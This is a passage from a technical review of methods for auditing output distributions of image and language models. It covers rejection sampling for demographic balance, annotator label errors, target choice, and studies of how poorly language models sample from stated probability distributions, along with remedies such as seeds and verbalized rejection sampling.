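An auditor could instead choose outputs whose proportions match the target as closely as possible. For 50 portraits in 16 groups, that means three or four from each group every time. Independent draws would vary more, with some groups appearing once and others six times. The coupon collector keeps this variation because it first draws the categories independently.

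The difference matters for any quantity that depends on pairs of outputs. Jiang and colleagues used the portraits to test a face-recognition system, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. They treated every portrait as a different person, so every match counted as false. False matches were far more common within a group than between groups. For HiDream, the system matched 94.7% of pairs within a group and 0.52% of pairs from different groups.

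Among 50 portraits there are 1,225 pairs. With independent draws from the target, one pair in 16 belongs to the same group, or about 77 pairs. Matching the proportions leaves only 54, which lowers the measured false-match rate:

| Selection of 50 HiDream portraits | Same-group pairs | False-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal independent draws | 76.6 | 6.404% |
| Coupon collector, cap of 200 calls | 72.6 | 6.099% |
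| Matched proportions | 54.0 | 4.670% |

The coupon collector was also closer to the ideal for Flux and Qwen. It fell slightly short each time because the cap sometimes stopped it before it filled the original draw.

### Faults within a category

The match rate within groups also suggests a lack of variety in the generated faces, which selection can't fix. The face-recognition system took 94.7% of HiDream's same-group pairs for the same person, so HiDream is probably drawing nearly the same face again and again. The rate was 83.0% for Qwen and 3.7% for Flux. The audit's headline figure of 6.404% is correct for these portraits, but it may reflect the image model's lack of variety more than the face-recognition system's accuracy on real people.

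*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports differences of this kind in three other models: Flux Schnell, Imagen 4 Fast and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. In all three, images labelled as Black resembled each other more than images of other groups did. Average skin lightness within that group also varied between models. On a scale from 0 to 100, it was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion and 50.1 for Imagen. A correction that used only the race label would not change these averages.

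Jiang and colleagues' last experiment shows the same limit with text. They asked GPT-5.5 to invent patients for testing health chatbots, each with a city and a ZIP code. The annotator was a US government file that ranks areas by social vulnerability, and the target was an equal share for each quarter of the ranking. One prompt named a quarter, and the model supplied a ZIP code in that quarter only 35.6% of the time. Nearly all the wrong ZIP codes were in more vulnerable areas than requested. Another prompt named a county and didn't mention vulnerability.

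Exact correction took 21.4 calls per patient with the first prompt and 1.74 with the county prompt. With the first prompt, five cities accounted for 39% of a typical batch of 50 patients before exact correction and 42% after. With the county prompt, that share was about 15% both before and after. An auditor choosing between prompts should therefore compare the variety within categories as well as the source rates.

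Selection can change other features that are correlated with the category. With the first prompt, 60% of the uncorrected patients lived in areas where housing costs were a heavy burden, and correction lowered this to between 35% and 41%. The share fell because the mix of categories changed, since correction does not alter the patients within each quarter.

### When the labels are wrong

The guarantee covers the labels, which may differ from the categories the user cares about. Suppose the annotator of the three-outcome generator mistakes 10% of As for Cs and makes no other errors. Because As are common, As labelled C make up 0.06 of all outputs and real Cs make up 0.10, so 37.5% of the outputs labelled C are really As. The coupon collector returns labels in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the true shares are 0.575, 0.3 and 0.125. The distance from the target is 0.075, which means the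 labelling error undoes three quarters of the correction.

Jiang and colleagues propose adjusting the label targets to compensate for the annotator's errors. If the auditor knows that 37.5% of outputs labelled C are actually As, label targets of 0.38 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.32 for C give true shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. However, the 37.5% depends on how common As and Cs are in the generator's output, as well as on the annotator. The auditor has to estimate it, for instance by checking a sample of labelled outputs by hand, and repeat this whenever the generator changes, so the method loses its main advantage. It also can't achieve every target, since no choice of label targets can raise the true share of C above 62.5%.

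Labels for people in images contain errors of this size. According to *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), the face classifier FairFace is 97% accurate for gender, 90% for race and 73% for age, and its age errors fall in neighbouring groups. Generated faces don't always have a correct label. Mucher and colleagues had two team members and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash label the apparent race of the people in 300 generated images. They measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.786 between the two people, 0.715 on average between a person and Gemini, and 0.463 for the Hispanic category.

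The same category accounted for most of the mismatches in the headshot study by Jiang and colleagues. When the prompt asked Flux for a Hispanic or Latino person, GPT-5.5 labelled 46.9% of the images Asian. The mismatches could come from Flux, GPT-5.5 or both. GPT-5.5 had to choose one of the 16 groups for every image, so even an ambiguous face counted as a clear member of some group.

### Categories the generator never produces

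If a category never appears, the coupon collector never stops sampling, and the early-stopping versions leave that category out. HiDream's plain prompt produced only three groups, and an even mix of them would still be a distance of 13/16 ≈ 0.81 from the uniform target. The auditor has to change the prompt to get the other groups.

A new prompt can change more than the category. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked five image models to draw objects such as cars and laptops "for" a particular group of people. They made 20 images for each combination of model, object and group. In 852 cases, all 20 images had the same value for some visual feature. For instance, every laptop that Flux 2 Pro drew for women was rose gold. Adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompt reduced the differences between groups by 31% on average. But with this wording, two of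 the three models tested produced less varied images within each group.

These were pictures of objects, so the effect on portraits may differ. But the coupon collector preserves whatever distribution the new prompts produce within each category. It can't restore the plain prompt's distribution, so the auditor should compare the two distributions for any group that appears under both kinds of prompt.

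### Who chooses the target

Jiang and colleagues let the user choose the target and take no position on which one is right. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, do the same with a system that rewrites prompts. The user can choose equal shares, shares based on population statistics, or shares they set themselves. A language model looks up the statistics and gives its sources and a confidence score, and the system records the chosen target so that others can check or dispute it.

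The choice of target distribution can determine which generator looks better. Mucher and colleagues compared three models with US census figures for particular occupations, places and surnames, using 100 images for each of 150 prompts. Total variation distance averaged 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion. However, they note that Stable Diffusion's large share of Asian faces is closer to the world's population than to the US population. Even an accurate match can be unwelcome. For example, about 5% of US lawyers are Black, and a school might prefer pictures that don't reproduce that share.

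A public body in the United States may be legally barred from imposing a target. Mucher and colleagues point out that the Supreme Court has called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional", and that requiring an AI company to meet demographic targets could amount to compelled speech. They argue that measuring a generator against census figures and publishing the result is legally safer.

One target also won't suit every prompt. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) found that existing methods for making images more diverse often produce implausible results for historical or culturally specific prompts. With the coupon collector, an auditor can set a different target for each prompt, such as equal shares of men and women for pictures of doctors, and can leave pictures of a pope uncorrected.

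## Audits of language models asked to sample from a stated distribution

If a prompt asks for one draw from "a Poisson distribution with mean 5", the auditor knows the target exactly and only has to collect answers and test them. Most such audits have found that language models fail badly, but one found samples closer to the target than those of an ordinary random number generator. The results differ mainly because the researchers asked for their samples in different ways.

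### Eleven models and fifteen distributions

Zhao and colleagues audited models on 15 target distributions, including the 0.7 coin, the uniform, the Gaussian, and heavy-tailed distributions such as the Cauchy. For each target, each model generated 1,000 values in a single response and another 1,000 through independent calls. They tested the three discrete targets with a chi-square test and the twelve continuous ones with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test against 1,000 reference draws. At their 1% significance level, a faithful sampler would pass all 15 tests about 86% of the time.

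| Model | Tests passed, one response | Tests passed, independent calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 of 15 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-OSS-120B | 2 each | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemma-3-27B | 1 each | 0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B, Mistral-Small-3.2, Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 0 |

The median model passed one of 15 tests (7%) in batch generation, and ten of the eleven models passed none with independent calls. Changing the significance level to 5% or 0.5% did not change the results for independent calls. Adjusting the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, did not help much either. Across four temperatures, GPT-4o and Gemma-3 together passed one of 120 tests with independent calls.

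In Zhao and colleagues' batch tests, the pass counts across all models were 11 of 33 for the simplest group of targets, 1 of 44 for the middle group and 6 of 88 for the most complex. These results don't quite support their conclusion that performance falls steadily as the distributions get more complex.

Some passing results also look closer to the target than independent sampling would usually produce. When GPT-4o listed its coin flips in one response, the share of ones was within 0.00004 of the target. Independent flips would typically miss by about 0.012, and would come within 0.00004 in fewer than 3% of lists.

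### Could rounding explain the failures?

Models often round their answers to one or two decimals, which the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test doesn't account for. With 1,000 values in each sample, the test rejects when the two cumulative curves differ by more than about 0.073. Rounding to two decimals shifts the curve by at most 0.0075 for any of the twelve continuous targets, too little to matter. Rounding to one decimal shifts it by up to 0.05 for the uniform distribution and 0.075 for the beta distribution, so an accurate sampler that rounds this way would often fail on both.

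The discrete targets show that rounding isn't the main cause. Their outcomes are whole numbers, yet the models failed 32 of the 33 discrete tests with independent calls and 30 of 33 in batch generation.

The size of the errors points the same way. Zhao and colleagues report the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the samples would have to move to match the target. Rounding to one decimal moves no value by more than 0.05, but with independent calls the distance was at least 0.08 for every model and every continuous target. (Extreme values make this measure unreliable for the Cauchy distribution, but rounding to one decimal shifts its cumulative curve by only 0.016.)

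Rounding may have caused a few of the narrow failures in batch generation. Kimi-K2's uniform list failed at a distance of 0.03, and rounding to one decimal place would by itself produce a distance of 0.025.

### Exam questions and image prompts

Zhao and colleagues also gave six of the models two practical tasks, again with 1,000 independent calls each. In one, the model wrote a medical exam question with four options, and the prompt asked for the correct answers to be evenly distributed among A, B, C and D. All six models failed. GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer at C in 54.6% of its questions and at A in 4.5%, so a student who always guessed C would score well above the intended 25%. GPT-4o put it at B in 46.8% and at D in 5.5%.

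A program can fix this by shuffling the four options after the model has written them, as long as no option or explanation refers to an option by letter. This takes less work than selecting among the questions.

In the other task, the model wrote a prompt for an image generator describing a person in a coat. The request specified the distributions of gender, race, height and coat colour:

| Attribute | Target | Some of the results |
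|---|---|---|
| Gender | 49.5% male | GPT-4o 75.0%, Llama-4-Scout 2.8% |
| Race or ethnicity | 20.0% Hispanic | GPT-4o 0%, Llama-4-Scout 42.9% |
| Height | Standard deviation of 10 cm | 0.9 cm (Llama-3.3-70B) to 5.6 cm (DeepSeek-V3.2) |
| Coat colour | Seven colours equally often | Llama-3.3-70B 96% green |

When Zhao and colleagues tested the attributes separately on five models, only DeepSeek's split between men and women passed, out of 20 results. The difficulty of controlling four attributes at once therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the models' failures.

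### The likeliest answer almost every time

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked language models to return 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, making 100 independent calls at each value of p. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 1 in 2% of calls when p was 0.45, and almost always when p was just above 0.5. Raising the temperature to its maximum had essentially no effect. All eight models they tested behaved like this.

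The models often calculated the correct probabilities even when they did not sample from them. In one task, a fragment of genetic material matched two genes, A and B, equally well, and earlier evidence favoured them in the ratio 40 to 60. All five models tested calculated that they should choose gene A 40% of the time, but they almost never chose it.

Most of the 0.7 coin results of Zhao and colleagues also fit this pattern, but DeepSeek-V3.2 missed the target by only 0.12 and Kimi-K2 by 0.18.

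Rejection sampling is a poor remedy for a generator that nearly always gives the most likely answer. Gemini's coin at p = 0.45 produced two ones in 100 calls, so the ratio bound is 0.45/0.02 = 22.5, and exact correction would take about 22 calls per kept flip. Two ones are too few to estimate this bound precisely, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 190.

### Why one study found sampling to be a strength

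Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, gave six models a table of outcomes with their frequencies and asked for a list of samples in one response. With 12 outcomes, the list had 84 samples. On average over 100 prompts, the lists from Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini had a smaller total variation distance from the target than samples from Python's random number generator.

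However, 84 independent draws from the 12-outcome distribution would be about 0.14 from it on average, so a model whose lists are closer on average must be balancing its answers. Pournemat and colleagues checked for this with the Durbin-Watson statistic, which is about 2 when neighbouring values are uncorrelated and near 0 when they are similar. It was about 0.15 for the best two models, and none of the six produced independent samples. One smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, wrote that it would repeat each outcome the required number of times but couldn't shuffle the result.

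They also asked GPT-4.1-mini for one sample per prompt. It then strongly favoured the common outcomes and rarely produced the rare ones, much as the models of Zhao and colleagues did under the same procedure of independent calls.

Yang and Zhang show how models balance the values in a list. When asked for two flips in one response, models still followed the likelier value on the first flip but often compensated for it on the second. If ten flips were independent and each had a 0.15 probability of being 1, a list would contain exactly one 1 about 35% of the time. Most of the models tested produced such lists far more often.

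The balanced list can be nearly the same each time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* compared ten separately generated lists of 20 values for each of five target distributions. The values appeared in almost the same order in each list, with rank correlations of at least 0.966.

In Pournemat and colleagues' tests, batch generation also worked less well when the model had to work out a conditional distribution from the table before sampling from it, and no model did this acceptably.

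### Tests of models released in 2026

More recent models still have the problem. In June 2026, Abaskohi and colleagues tested models on their 448 problems with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.4 passed 15.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 4.7%, and Qwen-3.5-2B, a much smaller model, passed 17.7%. Nemotron-3-Super-120B was consistently among the best, but no model passed more than 40%.

These rates are higher than the near-zero rate that Zhao and colleagues found with independent calls, but this test was much easier to pass. It rejected only when the p-value fell below 0.0001. With 100 answers per problem, that allows a gap of up to about 0.22 between the cumulative curves, three times what the earlier test allowed, so a failure here means a large error.

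The language of the prompt can affect a model's output distribution as much as the choice of model does. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT 5.1's fair coin flips split 54 to 46 in Chinese but were highly skewed in French and Spanish. Gemini 3.1 gave the same side every time in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always gave the same number when asked for a random whole number from −10 to 10.

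Gemini 3.5 Flash also failed the server patrol test by Gu and colleagues. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

### Errors in the model's own probabilities

Sampling software draws each token at random from the probabilities the model computes, so a better random draw doesn't help if those probabilities are wrong. Arabi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to flip a coin with a 0.005 chance of heads, and the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. Without training the model, they tried various prompts and sampling settings, the best of which removed only 19% of its error.

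The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may cause part of the skew. Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit and looked at the probabilities of the first token. OLMo3-7B-Think put 69% on the digit 3, while the raw model it came from put no more than 14% on any digit. Qwen3-8B and its raw version showed a similar contrast.

More training can also reduce the error. Arabi and colleagues generate a group of answers to the same prompt and reward each one by

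2 × (target probability of the answer − its share among the other answers).

For the three-outcome generator, the average rewards are about −0.2 for A, 0 for B and +0.2 for C, so training makes A rarer and C more common. Giving the whole group a single score for its overall fit wouldn't work, because the training method subtracts the group's average from each reward, which would leave zero for every answer.

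For a coin with a stated heads probability of 0.005, training reduced the model's probability of heads from 0.678 to 0.041, which is still about eight times too high. On types of distribution not included in the training, the median total variation distance was still 0.38 after subtracting the expected sampling noise. The method requires access to the model's weights, so the provider can use it but an outside auditor can't.

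### Supplying a random seed

Gu and colleagues worked around the problem by putting a random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt and asking the model to convert it into a draw from the target distribution. The model then does the same arithmetic as a program that samples the target directly, and all the randomness comes from the supplied number.

Without the supplied random number, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro failed every test on random digits, uniform numbers and Gaussian numbers, with p-values below 10⁻⁴¹. When given the number, all four Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test on digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed on Gaussian numbers. The four models had the same p-value for digits, 0.23, presumably because each made the same correct calculation from the same random numbers.

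Seeding doesn't work if the model picks the seed itself. Gu and colleagues found that models prefer certain seeds, just as they prefer certain answers. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) tries to reduce this bias by having the model write a long random string and then calculate its answer from the whole string. The error shrinks as the string gets longer, provided the model's choice of characters isn't too biased.

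A longer string can simulate a fair coin more accurately if the model writes its characters independently. Suppose a model writes strings of 0s and 1s this way, but writes 1 with probability 0.8. Using a single character as the coin gives an error of 0.3. If the model instead writes ten characters and answers "heads" when the number of 1s is odd, the error is only 0.5 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.003. But a model that writes nearly the same string in every call will give nearly the same answer each time, whatever the length.

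*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two seeds instead of one. Comparing the seeds can cancel a bias they share. If two strings are drawn independently from the same distribution and differ, each is equally likely to come first alphabetically, however uneven the distribution is.

Letting the model run code instead can also fail. In tests by Gu and colleagues, Gemini models wrote correct sampling code but got the same results from call to call, possibly because the software environment reset the random seed each time. Telling the models to seed the random number generator with the current time fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction. Calls made at almost the same moment could still produce biased results. Gu and colleagues recommend a sampling tool that keeps its state between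 calls.

### Verbalized rejection sampling

Xiao and colleagues use outside randomness in a different way. In their method, verbalized rejection sampling, a program proposes coin flips and the language model decides which ones to keep:

1. The program flips a fair coin to get a 0 or a 1.
2. A prompt describes the target and the fair coin in words, gives the proposed value, and asks the model to reason about it and answer T (accept) or F (reject).
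3. If the answer is T, the program keeps the value. Otherwise it flips again and sends a new prompt.

For a target of 0.7, a correct judge would accept all of the 1s and 3/7 (about 43%) of the 0s. This takes an average of 1.4 proposals per kept value, and the average is at most two for any target.

Xiao and colleagues collected 100 kept values for each of their 101 coins and scored them by summed absolute error, averaged over four wordings of the target. For Llama 3.1 70B, the score fell from 19.81 with direct requests to 6.08. It also fell for GPT-4.1-nano (21.00 to 11.00), DeepSeek-V3 (20.30 to 6.66), and Qwen 2.5 72B (20.27 to 5.47).

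With 100 draws, a perfect sampler's average absolute error at target p is about √(2/π) × √(p(1 − p)/100). Over the 101 targets, these errors add up to about 3.1, and chance would typically move that total by about 0.25. Llama's total of 6.08 is therefore well above what chance would produce. It averages 0.06 per target, of which the real bias accounts for between 0.03 and 0.06.

A generator that always returned the likelier value would score 25. Llama did no better (25.36) when the request stated only the probability of a 1. Stating both probabilities lowered its score to 12.50 or 16.59, depending on which came first. But the best wording differed between models, and reasoning longer before answering did not consistently improve the score.

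### Prompt or algorithm?

The improvement could come from the new prompt or from the outside coin. To separate them, Xiao and colleagues removed the coin and always proposed a 1, so all the randomness had to come from the model. They chose the targets so that the correct acceptance probability took the same 101 values as before. They also tried telling the model to calculate the ratio bound M, because it often left M out of its reasoning. The table gives the scores for Llama 3.1.

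| Method | Without the instruction about M | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 19.81 | – |
| Model judges, proposal always 1 | 11.86 | 18.45 |
| Model judges, proposal from a fair coin | 6.08 | 7.36 |

The new prompt therefore improves Llama's results even without the coin, and adding the coin improves them further. For GPT-4.1-nano, the prompt without the coin did worse than a direct request (26.68 against 21.00), but the full method nearly halved the error.

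Oddly, the correct formula made the results worse, perhaps because two errors had partly cancelled and it removed only one. Without M, the model overestimates how often it should accept an unlikely value, which would offset a tendency to reject such values too often. Xiao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Why a biased judge can still reduce bias

It may seem that the method only moves the problem, since accepting a 0 with probability 43% is itself a biased coin flip. But an error in that flip has a smaller effect on the result. Suppose the target is 0.7 and the judge accepts every 1 and a share a of the 0s. The share of ones among the kept values is

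0.5/(0.5 + 0.5a) = 1/(1 + a).

If the judge accepts a fraction a = 3/7 of the 0s, the share of ones is 0.7. If it accepts only 33% of them, an error of 0.10, the share is 0.75, an error of 0.05. For a target p of at least 0.5, a small error in a changes the share by about p² times as much. As long as the judge accepts every 1, the error in the share is never larger than the error in a, even when the error in a is large. Xiao and colleagues observed that the models made almost no errors when they should always accept, and they prove a similar worst-case result assuming that the judge accepts every 1. When the judge can err on both values, only the weaker bound from the discussion of estimation error applies.

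The coin helps even if the judge is deterministic. Suppose the judge accepts exactly when the correct acceptance probability is at least 0.5. For targets between 1/3 and 2/3 it accepts everything, so the kept values are fair coin flips. Outside that range it keeps only the more likely value. This gives a score of about 14, compared with 25 for always returning the more likely value.

In one published log, Llama followed this rule when the target was 0.75 and the proposed value was 0. It correctly calculated an acceptance probability of 1/3, wrote that it had no random number generator, and rejected the value because 1/3 is below 0.5. It also wrote that rejection sampling doesn't work this way. Llama can't have followed the rule every time, because its overall score of 6.08 is much better than 14.

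The method helps less with more complex targets. Xiao and colleagues also asked for the number of ones in several flips, using 11 target probabilities. The method cut Llama's error by 61% for one flip (from 1.32 to 0.52) but by only 33% for five (from 4.08 to 2.74). Rejection also takes more proposals as the number of flips grows. With five flips and a target probability of 0.9, exact rejection from a fair coin takes 1.8⁵ ≈ 19 proposals per kept value.

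### Compared with a random number generator

The program that flips the fair coin could also sample the target distribution exactly, without calling the model. Verbalized rejection sampling takes up to two model calls per flip, each with a written explanation, and still leaves some bias.

Xiao and colleagues agree that a random number generator is better when one is available. They argue that some systems don't let the model run code, that users may be able to describe a distribution in words but not program it, and that the experiments show what models can do unaided.

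The first argument is weaker than it looks because their method already needs a program outside the model to flip coins and count the accepted values. That program could instead put a random number in the prompt. The results of Gu and colleagues suggest that a capable model would then correctly convert the number into a sample from the target distribution in a single call, at least for simple distributions.

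The method might be more useful for distributions that a model can recognise but nobody can write as a formula. Llama 3.1 was much better at judging whether 100 flips came from a given coin than at producing such flips. Xiao and colleagues suggest extending the method to distributions described only in words or by examples, but they tested it only on coins and counts of coin flips, which have known formulas.
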